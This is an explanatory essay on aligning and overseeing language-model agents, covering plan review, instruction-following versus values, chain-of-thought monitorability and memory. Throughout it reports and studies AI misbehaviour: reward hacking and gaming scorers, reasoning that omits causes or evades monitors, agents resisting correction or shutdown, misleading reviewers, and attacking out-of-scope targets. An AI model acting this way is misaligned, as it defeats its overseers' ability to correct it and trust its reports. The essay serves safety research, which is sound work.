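The reward used to train a system may not express what the designer wants. Researchers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the brick over. A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. One system learned to open chests when keys were scarce, then kept collecting keys after they became plentiful. It is also hard to read the goals of such a system from its weights.

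A developer can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, or tell it that keys matter only for opening chests. The agent's beliefs, goals and plans are stored in files as sentences that people can read, although the model that processes them remains opaque.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini then adjusted estimates that Carlsmith published in 2021. The estimates are conditional on someone building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with human-level ability in most areas. The probability of each step is also conditional on the earlier steps having happened, so the probabilities multiply.

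| Step | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AGI that doesn't | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that lead them to seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

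Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini offered the two sets of reductions as illustrations. They thought the risk should fall by a factor of about ten.

The very low figures depend on treating the argument as certainly correct. The first three reductions all rest on the claim that language agents are easy to direct and monitor, so if that claim is wrong, they fail together. Someone who thinks the claim has an even chance of being right should average 10% and 0.05% to get about 5%.

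Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recommended investing in language agents instead of agents trained by reinforcement learning, but that contrast has also weakened because today's leading agents are both. An agent's written goals may be clear even when the rewards used to train its model were not. An agent that looks for a way to make an automated scorer record a pass is doing something like flipping the brick.

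### A character with the user's goals

Herd expects the written goal to govern an agent because of how language models learn. A model trained to continue human writing can imitate many kinds of people. If the prompt describes an assistant with certain goals, the most likely continuation is what that assistant would say or do.

He adapted a joke among AI researchers that a chatbot is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from horror fiction, wearing a smiley-face mask. In an agent, he argued, the mask is the character that talks and uses the tools, and the code prompts the network to play that character as often as necessary. As long as the network has no goals of its own, the agent should keep pursuing the goals its user wrote. To do harm deliberately, the network would have to deceive the larger system it is part of.

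Herd recognised that a model might slip out of character. In the "Waluigi effect", a model that starts out playing a good character ends up playing a bad one. Fiction reveals seeming heroes to be villains much more often than the reverse, so a model may be more likely to slip into villainy than to return from it. Herd proposed keeping prompt histories short and starting fresh calls often, so that a bad character has little time to emerge or act.

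The main objection is that training may give the network dispositions that persist in every character it plays. Herd himself makes much of this argument in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025). He lists four aims in current training: predicting text, following instructions, refusing harmful requests and solving hard problems. He worries most about the last, because it optimises fairly strongly for correct answers, a goal not closely connected to human interests. A model rewarded for passing tests might try to pass them by any available means, whether its prompt describes a careful shopping assistant or a security researcher.

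Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the related worry that a future model might develop its own goals and hide them in the plans it wrote for an agent. They replied that the model doesn't know its output controls an agent or how the agent works. Because its weights stay fixed, it could pursue a long-term scheme only by leaving notes in the agent's memory, where people could read them.

This reply fits today's agents poorly. Their prompts describe the tools they control, and developers train models in scaffolds similar to the ones they will run in. A disposition from training can also persist without secret notes, because the same weights produce it in every call.

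Experiments suggest that written goals strongly influence an agent's behavior but don't fully control it. More explicit prompts reduced goal drift in the simulated investment fund, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally attacked targets that AISI had clearly ruled out of scope. Herd says that current models rarely fail to follow instructions, but one failure in a thousand would be far too many for safety. At that rate, an agent making a thousand independent decisions would have a 63% chance of at least one failure.

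### How much one call can do

A commenter on Herd's 2023 proposal offered a different reason for optimism. The network is opaque and may have unwanted tendencies, but a single forward pass is plausibly too small a computation to be very dangerous. Any more complex computation has to pass through the architecture around the network, where people can read and edit the text.

Reasoning models weaken this reply because a single call to one can contain many passes through the network. Suppose an agent from 2023 wrote 100 tokens in each of 200 calls, and a reasoning model now writes 20,000 tokens in one call. Both run the network about 20,000 times, but the older agent returned control to the code 200 times and the reasoning model returns it only once. Each return gives the code a chance to check the work, restate the goal or stop the run.

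Larger networks can do more in a single pass, but the limit on each pass still applies. The limit on a single call has mostly disappeared. The commenter's argument now depends on whether anyone reads the chain of thought and whether that text reflects the computation that produced the answer. Another commenter doubted that even an unscaffolded model is safe, since a large enough one might become an AGI by simulating a very intelligent person.

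### Reviewing a plan before acting

Herd did not expect a written goal to be enough by itself. In *Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (2023), he proposed that separate calls to a model should examine each plan before the agent carries it out:

1. The planner writes its plan in words.
2. The code starts a fresh call, which sees the plan and the goals but not the conversation that led to the plan. It asks how likely the plan is to achieve the goals.
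3. Further calls ask how the plan could fail and what its worst side effect might be.
4. For each bad outcome, several new calls with differently worded prompts estimate its probability, and the code averages the answers.
5. If an outcome is too likely and too severe, the code sends the plan back for revision or asks a person. Otherwise, the agent acts.

Herd compares the fresh call to a newcomer who reviews a committee's plan without having attended its meetings. The fresh call doesn't start from the text that may have led the planner to a bad plan, such as the planner's own earlier reasoning or instructions hidden in a web page.

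Suppose the hairbrush agent's planner again proposes opening a second account, so that the new-customer discount brings the sixteen-dollar brush under the customer's limit. One reviewer finds that the plan meets the request. Another warns that the shop might close the customer's existing account for abusing the offer. Three model calls estimate the chance of this at 10%, 25% and 40%, an average of 25%, and rate its severity at 6 out of 10. Suppose also that the code must ask a person about any outcome with at least a 20% chance and a severity of at least 5. This time it asks the customer, who decides to wait for a sale.

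### When reviewer and planner make the same mistake

Suppose the agent finds a thirteen-dollar brush with "boar-style" bristles, which are nylon. The planner takes the phrase to mean natural bristles and proposes buying the brush. The reviewers run on the same model and misread it too, so they put the chance of the wrong material at 1%, 2% and 3%. The average is 2%, so the agent buys the wrong brush. Averaging reduces random variation between calls, but it can't correct a mistake common to all of them.

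The planner might also describe the product as "a boar-bristle brush" and leave out the shop's wording. Even a better reviewer would then have to open the product page or look up the material to catch the mistake.

A reviewer that shares the planner's mistakes can be much less valuable than its accuracy suggests. Suppose 10% of plans are harmful and a reviewer normally catches 90% of the harmful ones. In the last column of the table, half of the harmful plans come from a blind spot shared by the planner and the reviewers, so no reviewer catches them.

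| Reviewers | Harmful plans that pass, if errors are independent | Harmful plans that pass, with a shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 1% | 5.5% |
| Two | 0.1% | 5.05% |

A second reviewer that shares the first one's blind spot adds almost nothing. Herd acknowledges that existing models have dramatic blind spots, and he suggests using different models as well as fresh calls. This should help, although models trained on much the same text may still misread the same phrase. Tools that supply new evidence provide independence more reliably.

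A plan's wording can also influence its reviewer. Herd notes that a plan containing a phrase such as "this very safe and beneficial plan" might be approved because of that phrase. He saw no obvious pressure on models to write this way, but repeated revision could create some. If a reviewer has an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each version of a harmful plan, and the planner can submit 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The code should therefore limit the number of attempts and treat repeated rejection as a warning.

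Training could create a stronger pressure to mislead the reviewer. Herd told a commenter that his reviewer would only block actions and play no part in training. The commenter replied that developers would have good reason to keep training the whole agent by reinforcement learning. If approved plans then led to more reward, the agent would learn to do whatever gets plans approved, including misleading the reviewer.

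Herd gave no figures for how many harmful plans his review would catch, and there seems to be no published test of the full procedure from 2025 or 2026. The mixed results on self-correction are reason for both hope and caution.

### Training an agent to deliberate about its goals

A developer can also train a model to do these reviews itself. In *System 2 Alignment* (2025), Herd groups this with other ways of using deliberate reasoning to keep an agent pursuing its goals. The name comes from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thought and System 2 is slower reasoning that builds one thought on another. Herd discusses using System 2 reasoning to review actions, deliberate about a question, and decide which thoughts are worth pursuing.

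His main example is deliberative alignment, a method that OpenAI announced in December 2024:

1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. It puts the relevant safety rules in the model's prompt and collects answers whose chains of thought refer to them. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on these examples, so that the model learns to recall and apply the rules unprompted.
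3. In a round of reinforcement learning, a second model that can see the rules scores the final answers.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user hides a forbidden request in a cipher. The trained model decodes the message, recalls the rule and refuses, whereas a model that responds by habit may miss the trick. Herd finds OpenAI's tests fairly convincing, though he notes that similar training seems to have improved mathematics and coding much more than rule-following.

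He doesn't consider the method full alignment, because it controls which questions a model answers, not what an autonomous agent pursues. But a developer could have the second model check other things, such as whether the chain of thought followed the developer's instructions as intended, or whether a new subgoal would prevent people from finding out about the plan. It could also check whether a new belief would change the meaning of a goal, for example if the agent decided that "person" includes any sentient being.

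An agent trained to consider its goals can do so at any point in its reasoning, including places where no programmer thought to add a check. But the same model then plans and reviews in the same context, and Herd expects an agent that asks itself whether it really wants to do something to answer yes, since that's why it was planning to do it. A scripted reviewer can start from a clean context, and the code can block the action. Herd has no good solution for enforcing an outside decision on a thoroughly trained agent, which might read a message telling it to do something else and then return to its original plan.

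### Asking a person

Herd wants people to make the decision when a plan could have serious consequences. He thinks users will also want this for ordinary reasons, because an agent can waste a lot of money on pointless research. Depending on the decision, the agent's rule could be to wait for an answer, carry on if nobody is available, or make its best guess.

The third rule would be dangerous if applied to permissions, because Astra sometimes mistook an automated reply for approval in AISI's test. The code should therefore accept approval for a consequential action only from an identified person, and treat silence as a refusal.

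False alarms are another problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 plans, of which 10 are harmful, and its automated reviewer flags 90% of the harmful plans and 1% of the harmless ones. A person then receives about 109 warnings, of which only 9 are real. After dozens of false alarms, the person may start approving plans without reading them. Herd worries that human review would be sloppy and give a false sense of security, but thinks it could still help as one layer among several.

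A 2025 essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog recommends a similar strategy of building many largely independent ways to catch and correct a misaligned model. It compares these safeguards to the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The benefit of adding safeguards depends heavily on their independence, as the calculation for two reviewers shows.

### Do developers need these safeguards anyway?

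Researchers call the extra resources needed to make a system safe its alignment tax. Herd expects plan review to have a low tax, because developers will want to check whether plans work and can use the same calls to check whether they are harmful. The review of the second account in the hairbrush example used nine calls if it estimated the odds of two bad outcomes three times each, so reviewing every small step would take many calls. Herd suggests reviewing more important decisions more thoroughly. The agent then has to recognise important decisions, and if it misjudges one, it could skip the review entirely.

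Evidence from agents' performance casts some doubt on the fourth premise. Strong models gained little from extra layers in Brilliantov and colleagues' tests, so developers may not need elaborate plan reviews for ordinary work. Herd also recommends short histories and fresh calls, but agents did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when they kept their earlier reasoning or a good summary of it. He describes an agent as something between an individual and a committee whose members change with every call. An agent resembles an individual more when each call receives more context, and recent designs have moved toward providing more.

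The premise is more plausible for training than for separate review. OpenAI made deliberative alignment by adapting a method it had already developed to improve reasoning. Herd admits that developers will feel pressure to weaken any review that uses too many resources or blocks too many plans, and a separate reviewer is easy to remove.

### Fowler's objections and Drexler's alternative

In *Scaffolded LLMs*, Fowler raises three concerns about this optimism. One is that seemingly clear language may be hard to interpret accurately, even when nothing pushes the system to hide its meaning. If the hairbrush agent writes "sort out the discount" in its plan, a reader may assume it will look for a code, but its next call might open a second account.

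Fowler also warns of selection pressure towards systems that deceive or manipulate people, or even evade selection by spreading on their own. This matters for Herd's claim that an agent without reinforcement learning has no direct pressure to deceive. A search like Meta-Harness keeps the scaffolds with the best scores, so it could favour one that misleads the scorer, even though the search doesn't change the model's weights.

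The third concern is that an agent built from separate modules can more easily change itself, for example by rewriting a prompt or calling a different model. A reviewer would offer little protection if the agent could edit the reviewer's instructions, so those instructions need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

Eric Drexler's open agency model, which he proposed in 2022, goes further in separating the parts. It divides the work into stages that different AI systems and people can carry out:

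1. Set goals and generate plans.
2. Evaluate the plans and choose one.
3. Carry it out.
4. Assess the result.

To buy the hairbrush, several models might each propose a purchase, others might compare the proposals, and the customer might choose one. A final program would then be allowed to make one payment of up to fifteen dollars to that shop. No single component would need to combine a lasting goal, memory of the whole task and control of the money. In Herd's design, one agent does most of this in a loop, and the reviewer interrupts it.

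The open agency model suits decisions that people can make in stages, such as whether to build a bridge. It's less convenient for debugging a program, where each result changes the next step and a handover after every command would be slow. The agents that did best in Brilliantov and colleagues' tests worked in one continuous session, which suggests that strict separation may reduce performance. Even when separate, planners and evaluators that run on similar models could miss the same problems.

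### Following instructions or holding good values

A reviewer has to check plans against some standard. Developers could try to give an AI system good values and let it act on them, or they could make it follow instructions. Herd favours instruction-following for the first AGIs. He calls his version "do what I mean and check" and compares it to how a good employee behaves. A good employee who is asked to raise sales of one product doesn't do it by taking customers from the company's other product, and checks with the employer before spending the whole budget on a new division.

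He gives several reasons. Developers don't have to define human values precisely enough to last forever before switching the system on. The people in charge can correct mistakes as the system becomes more capable, and can order it to be honest about its intentions and help with its own alignment. Developers already train models to follow instructions, and the people who make the decision will like keeping control. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* also argues that instruction-following tolerates more error. Even a small flaw in an AI system's long-term goals could be disastrous if the system pursued them extremely hard, but safe instruction-following doesn't depend mainly on such goals.

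An agent that follows instructions might not be corrigible, meaning willing to be inspected, corrected or shut down by the people responsible, although the two seem to go together. In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, Herd explains that an agent whose strongest goal is to complete its last instruction has a reason to prevent anyone from giving it a new one. He considers two changes, but the first creates a new problem.

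| Strongest goal | If someone wants to change the task | If someone wants to shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the last instruction | Reason to resist | Reason to resist |
| Stay open to future instructions | Accepts | Reason to resist, since it could follow no more instructions |
| Shut down when told, then stay open to instructions, then complete the last one | Accepts | Accepts |

Herd thinks developers might well use the ranked list in the last row, even though it looks like a clumsy hack, because models can already prioritise several goals fairly well. The list would still need a rule against pressuring people into giving convenient instructions. The table also assumes that the agent consistently follows its strongest goal, which current models may not do.

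He had described a version of this conflict in 2023. He suggested giving an agent an additional goal of keeping its goals stable over time, but pointed out in a footnote that this conflicts with corrigibility and with letting people inspect the agent's thoughts, because a user who sees those thoughts may decide to change its goals.

An agent must also identify the people it should obey, resist impostors and know what to do if those people disagree or die. Users can get past current models' restrictions with carefully written prompts, which is called jailbreaking, and more emphasis on obedience might make a model obey those prompts too. Developers therefore also train models to refuse harmful requests, which gives an agent several competing aims. Herd thinks an agent's eventual goals become much harder to predict if it can reason about these aims and remember its conclusions.

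One commenter argued that this makes good values necessary sooner than Herd supposes. Refusal training produces something like a reflex, and no list of forbidden actions can cover everything a capable agent might do for one person at another's expense. The agent has to weigh the consequences for other people, which requires values. Another commenter argued that an agent has to understand its user's values to interpret an instruction, so following instructions perfectly may amount to sharing those values.

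Obedience and good values still differ as targets when the user wants something harmful or the agent is wrong about what is good. If a customer tells the hairbrush agent to post false reviews until a shop gives a refund, a purely obedient agent does so, while one with good values refuses. If the customer orders a plastic brush, an agent that cares about waste might buy a wooden one and dismiss the customer's complaint as mistaken. Obedience makes an agent's errors about what is good easier to correct, but it offers no protection against harmful instructions.

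Herd conceded that developers might mix the two, and that he had not examined value alignment in as much detail. He prefers to use obedient AI to help work out how to give later systems good values. He thinks Max Harms's proposal to make correctability an agent's only goal would probably be a better target, because it avoids both the conflict over new instructions and the mixture of aims. But he doubts that developers will adopt it, because they would have to replace their current training goals. As of September 2026, Herd still works on the assumption that instruction-following will be the target. He thinks people can probably align agents up to roughly human ability and independence, after which "it gets really dicey".

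### Careless and malicious users

An agent that reliably does what its user wants is dangerous if the user wants something harmful. Herd said in 2023 that natural language alignment doesn't address this problem, and that open-source agents could make it much worse. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini excluded deliberate misuse, so their estimates of 0.05% and 1.9% cover only accidental loss of control.

The features that make natural language alignment attractive also make it easier for malicious and careless users to do harm. Anyone can write a goal in ordinary language, and a scaffold takes little work to build or change. A malicious user with an open model can delete the harm-reduction goal and the reviewer, then use the planning and memory for fraud. A careless user can do damage without removing anything, for example by telling an agent to get a refund "whatever it takes" and approving every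 request for permission. A company that hosts a model can refuse service or monitor its use, but it can't do either when the model runs on someone else's computer.

Herd has become more worried about this over time. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), he concluded that humanity might survive, but not indefinitely, if a few governments controlled a handful of superintelligent systems. A year later, he argued that such systems would probably give an advantage to whoever attacked first, and that governments could realistically limit their spread only by taking control early. He suggested an agreement between the United States and China, comparing it to the US-Soviet cooperation that slowed the spread of nuclear weapons.

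This would give very few people control of extremely powerful AI. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), Herd is cautiously optimistic about that outcome. He argues that people tend to become better in good circumstances, and that someone with nearly perfect power and knowledge would be in the best circumstances possible. His collaborator, who writes as cousin_it, holds the more common view that rule by one or a few people with obedient AI would probably be terrible for everyone else.

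## What can be learned from reading an agent's reasoning

When an agent reasons in ordinary language, people have a chance to notice a bad plan before it does harm. This depends on three conditions, any of which can fail while the other two hold: people can read the text, the text describes what caused the agent's action, and someone reviews enough of it.

Suppose the hairbrush agent reasons in its own shorthand, such as "k7 q− v3 → k7". The symbols determine the agent's choice, and the log fits on one page, but the customer can't understand it.

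In a second case, the log is short and clear. The agent writes that it chose the thirteen-dollar brush for its natural bristles. After the shop reorders its page, the agent buys a different brush and gives the same reason. Position on the page decided both purchases, but the agent never mentions it in the log.

In a third case, the agent writes that it will open a second account to get a discount, and it does so for that reason. But 50,000 customers are using such agents that day, and nobody reads this log.

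*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers often treat evidence for one such claim as evidence for another. It calls for every claim about oversight to list which links researchers have tested and which they have only assumed.

### What has to pass through text

A scaffold makes some of a model's reasoning visible because anything the model needs from an earlier call has to reach it as text, such as a plan, a note or a message from another agent. Someone with the complete log can therefore see everything that could have influenced a given call, apart from what the model learned in training.

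Within a call, the model has more freedom. It can choose a brush before it writes anything, then give whatever reason sounds best.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes a limit on this freedom. In a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models, each pass moves information up through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can return to an early one only as a written token. If a network has 100 layers and each performs one step, a problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, needs at least ten passes. At least nine tokens must then carry results from one pass to the next.

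Models have to write out their reasoning when a task is hard enough. They often do so on easier tasks too, but later training may remove this tendency. Korbak and colleagues add that even the text a model has to write could carry meanings people can't decode, or could look harmless while the incriminating part of the reasoning stays inside the network. Some harmful actions may also need little reasoning.

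Models can do more and more work without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test by AISI on competition mathematics without written reasoning. Astra had a 50% chance of solving problems that take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI notes that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. Even so, the result weakens the argument that a single forward pass does too little computation to be very dangerous.

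A different architecture, the looped transformer, could move still more work out of the text because it runs the same layers several times before writing each token. Fortune (2026) described reports that Astra works this way, but *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed them. Several safety experts told Fortune that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might extend the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

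*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found that adding loops had mixed effects in two small looped models. In tests that encouraged concealment, more loops made the reasoning less informative on logic, science and engineering questions with a planted answer. Results on the other five tasks stayed fairly stable.

### Hints that models use but don't mention

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) tested whether written reasoning reports a cause that the researchers had planted:

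1. The model answers a multiple-choice question.
2. It gets the same question with a hint pointing to a different answer, such as a remark that a professor favours that answer.
3. If it switches to the hinted answer, the researchers infer that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the chain of thought mentions using the hint.

"Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" tested whether models mention hints that change their answers. It added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a model switched to the hinted answer, checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Averaged over several kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Someone relying on the reasoning to reveal the hint would have missed most of its effects.

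In *Unspoken Hints* (2025), models mentioned hints far more often when the hints were equations than when they were bare answers. This fits the distinction between necessary and optional text, since a model can copy an answer without mentioning the hint but may need to work through an equation in writing.

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reproduced the basic result with three smaller models, which left out the hint in at least 80% of cases. But they object to calling every omission unfaithful. A short explanation has to leave out some causes, and a hint can shape the written reasoning without being mentioned in it. For example, a "bestseller" label might lead the hairbrush agent to list only that brush's merits, and the list would then help cause the purchase without mentioning the label.

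To separate incomplete from misleading explanations, Zaman and Srivastava sampled 128 responses per question and estimated how often at least one of *k* responses would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the estimate for one model was close to 90% at *k* = 16. Extra samples hardly helped when the hint was in the question's metadata or marked with black squares.

This supports the criticism of the test but is less reassuring to an auditor. If each response independently had a 25% chance of mentioning the hint, at least one of 16 responses would mention it 99% of the time. But the agent acts on only one response, which would omit the hint 75% of the time.

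Asking the agent about its reasons afterwards may be worse than reading the original log. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted fragments into models' reasoning, such as an instruction to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had misused his name. The fragments affected the answers, but the models did not disclose this. In such a case, the log contains a cause of the answer that the later explanation omits.

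### What monitors could detect in 2026

A person checking an agent may not need a full explanation of its behaviour, because reasoning text can be useful evidence without being faithful (*Learning to Be Monitored*, 2026). For example, an agent's false excuse for opening a second account still reveals that it opened one. Researchers therefore also measure monitorability, which *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) defines as how accurately a monitor can predict a chosen property of an agent's actions.

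OpenAI's tests ask a second model whether a hint influenced the answer, which steps led to a solution, or whether the agent did something improper, such as cheating on a coding task. The monitor sees only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or both. OpenAI summarises its performance with

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of the real cases and clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every case scores 0 because it clears none of the others.

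In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra showed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". The monitor scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning when it had access to the reasoning alone. It also scored lower on Astra when it had the full record. It scored higher on Astra than on Sol when it had only the actions, partly because Astra's final answers cited the planted influence more often.

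Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. Its reasoning was more often empty and more likely to omit the evidence that the monitor needed. In several tests, the gap largely closed when the two models' reasoning was equally long, but in two others it remained. One of those two used health questions that included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning appeared to justify them without relying on the opinion.

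OpenAI also measured controllability, a model's ability to follow instructions about how it writes its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 in 1.7%. AISI found a similar increase, from 48% for Sol to 93% for Astra. A model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which compared 12 models, found that the relationship between controllability and monitorability depends on the instruction and the test.

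In its launch announcement, OpenAI attributed the finding to tests that explicitly asked Astra to evade monitoring. This understates the evidence, because the decline described above appeared in tests with no such request. When OpenAI asked for evasion, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could conceal the long reasoning that complex tasks require, so the risk may be mostly limited to tasks it can do with little or no written reasoning.

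Other developers reported smaller changes. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than the company's past models but still legible and informative. Anthropic reported slightly higher controllability for Claude Mythos 5.1 than for Mythos Preview. Each company uses its own tests, so these results can't establish which model is easiest to monitor.

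### Who can read what

Information must pass between calls as text, but the customer may not be able to read that text. With retained reasoning, the developer's service can store the chain of thought and add it to the next call. OpenAI explains that for GPT-5.6, the customer's code only has to send the identifier of the previous response. The customer's own log may therefore contain only that identifier, without the reasoning.

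This creates a conflict with capability. Agents scored much higher on ARC-AGI-3 with retained reasoning and compaction, but ARC Prize describes the retained material as an "opaque reasoning state (which we don't see)". Astra's notes were visible in the lower-scoring Standard harness, though their dense shorthand was sometimes hard to read.

For a model that a company offers only through its own service, access typically looks like this:

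| Material | Developer | Customer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity inside the network | Yes | No | Only by special agreement |
| Raw chain of thought | Yes | Often a summary at most | Only by agreement |
| Plans, notes and messages | Whatever passes through its service | Yes, if they are in the customer's scaffold | Whatever others share |
| Actions and results | Whatever passes through its service | Yes | Whatever others share |

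Anyone who runs an open-weight model can inspect all four.

A summary of an agent's reasoning is a poor substitute for the original. Li and colleagues point out that summarising can remove hesitation and self-correction, or make the reasoning seem more coherent than it was. Summaries may also be missing, as up to 80% were from long simulated hacking runs in AISI's tests of Astra. Developers train models to make their outputs look helpful and harmless, so visible notes may be less candid than a chain of thought that developers don't grade during training. However, outsiders seldom see that chain of thought.

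Auditors' access to models' reasoning varies. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version of Astra and could see its reasoning for two of them. Apollo couldn't see Sol's reasoning, so it compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5. Several developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR for a pilot assessment.

Developers have reason to withhold this text because competitors could train on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman therefore recommend giving access to qualified third parties, along with details of the model's architecture that would show whether complex reasoning still has to pass through text. Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on showing the text to all users, because public embarrassment could push developers to train models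 to write reasoning that looks safe.

### More text than people can read

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, each of which writes 500,000 tokens of reasoning a day. A token averages about three-quarters of a word, so the agents write about 375 million words a day. A careful reader can read 250 words a minute for six hours a day, or 90,000 words, so the company would need about 4,200 readers to read everything.

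- The agents write 1,000 × 500,000 × 0.75 = 375 million words a day.
- One reader covers 250 × 60 × 6 = 90,000 words a day.
- Reading everything would take about 4,170 people, or more than four per agent.

A team of ten could read 0.24% of the text. If one agent's log contained a dangerous plan, the ten readers, choosing whole logs at random, would have roughly a one in 400 chance of reading that log the same day. If an automated reviewer selected 1% of the text, about 42 people could read the selection, but they would not see the rest.

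OpenAI uses automated monitors on all of Astra's tool-using traffic, both internally and in the released product. The monitors check reasoning and actions, and can stop work that seems unauthorised. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI has said its monitoring of reasoning would probably have caught the agents that attacked Hugging Face if it had been running. Nobody can test that claim directly, but the case shows that readable reasoning offers no protection unless it is monitored.

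An automated reviewer is usually another language model. OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests used Sol, Astra's predecessor, to monitor Astra. A related model may be good at following Astra's compressed style, but it may also share Astra's blind spots. Davies and Bearman also list collusion between a monitor and the model it watches as a possible failure.

Li and colleagues tested how well a jury of three OpenAI models could judge another model's analyses. DeepSeek-14B, a small open-weight reasoning model, analysed code for security flaws, and the jury labelled each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. The test was generous to the jury, which saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its label matched the human label in 42% of 59 cases, while choosing "correct" every time would have matched in 53%. Across analyses by DeepSeek-14B and two larger models,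 the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In one case, DeepSeek-14B claimed that hidden null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, made a program reserve too little memory. The functions that measured and copied the text all stopped at the same null character, so the null characters could not have caused this problem. All three jurors accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it.

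A human expert with the same materials agreed moderately well with the original human labels (κ = 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's agreement with either person was about 0.15. A stricter rubric only reversed the jury's bias, so that it accepted almost nothing. This was a small test on specialised material, and newer reviewers might do better, but it shows that a reviewer can have all the relevant text and still misjudge it.

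Honest reasoning can also cause a monitor to raise false alarms. In OpenAI's coding tests, Sol sometimes tried an improper shortcut and then removed it, and the monitor flagged some of these runs even though the final result was acceptable. Training models to avoid suspicious wording might reduce these false alarms, but it might also make the reasoning less informative.

### Keeping the reasoning readable

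The most common recommendation is to leave the reasoning text out of the reward. If training grades only the result, it does not directly reward reasoning that looks good. If training penalises every chain of thought that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning it, and the grader may be unable to tell which. Davies and Bearman cite Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) on the danger that such penalties lead models to hide their intentions while continuing to cheat.

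Developers can also affect the reasoning text by accident. Training that makes final answers look good may change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) adds that the reasoning can leak into what a grader sees, and finds that a badly specified reward can itself make a model harder to monitor. Earlier research found that models rewarded only for results can drift away from readable English.

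Astra's training suggests that avoiding direct pressure on chains of thought isn't enough to keep them readable. OpenAI is fairly confident that it didn't significantly grade Astra's chains of thought, yet the model's control over them rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI doesn't yet know why. It is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain the difference in control. Control did rise along with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. If ordinary gains in ability have this effect, avoiding that pressure more carefully may only slow the loss of readable reasoning.

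In the meantime, a customer could pay for more written reasoning on consequential tasks, since OpenAI's monitors generally did better when models wrote more. But this approach relies partly on the model's tendency to explain itself, because a capable model may not need the extra text to reach its answer.

Developers could also train models to produce readable reasoning. *Learning to Be Monitored* develops three methods for this. However, any method that rewards the reasoning text risks teaching a model to satisfy the monitor. Korbak and colleagues don't rule out supervising the reasoning, since this might improve a model's behaviour enough to justify some loss of monitorability. They want developers to measure that loss and consider using an earlier version of the model if the loss is too large.

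Davies and Bearman propose that developers make such losses visible by regularly reporting five things: outside access to the reasoning, its legibility, its faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the reasoning improves on monitoring actions alone. Each of these has been reported by at least one leading developer, but none has reported all five. Reporting a loss may not be enough to change a developer's decisions. OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline and released the model anyway, arguing that it was better aligned than Sol. It says it will not accept further decline beyond a limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but the system card doesn't specify the limit.

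## How memory can change an agent's goals

A person who reads an agent's reasoning sees what it is thinking in one run. Long-term memory can carry a conclusion from that run into hundreds of later ones. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that this can change what an agent in effect pursues, although nobody has edited its written goal. His argument has four steps:

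1. Agents that remember what they work out are more useful, so developers will build them.
2. An agent mostly stores conclusions that affect how it acts, because others aren't worth keeping.
3. Most of these conclusions only help it pursue its goals, but some change how it interprets them.
4. Its behaviour can therefore change while the written goal stays the same.

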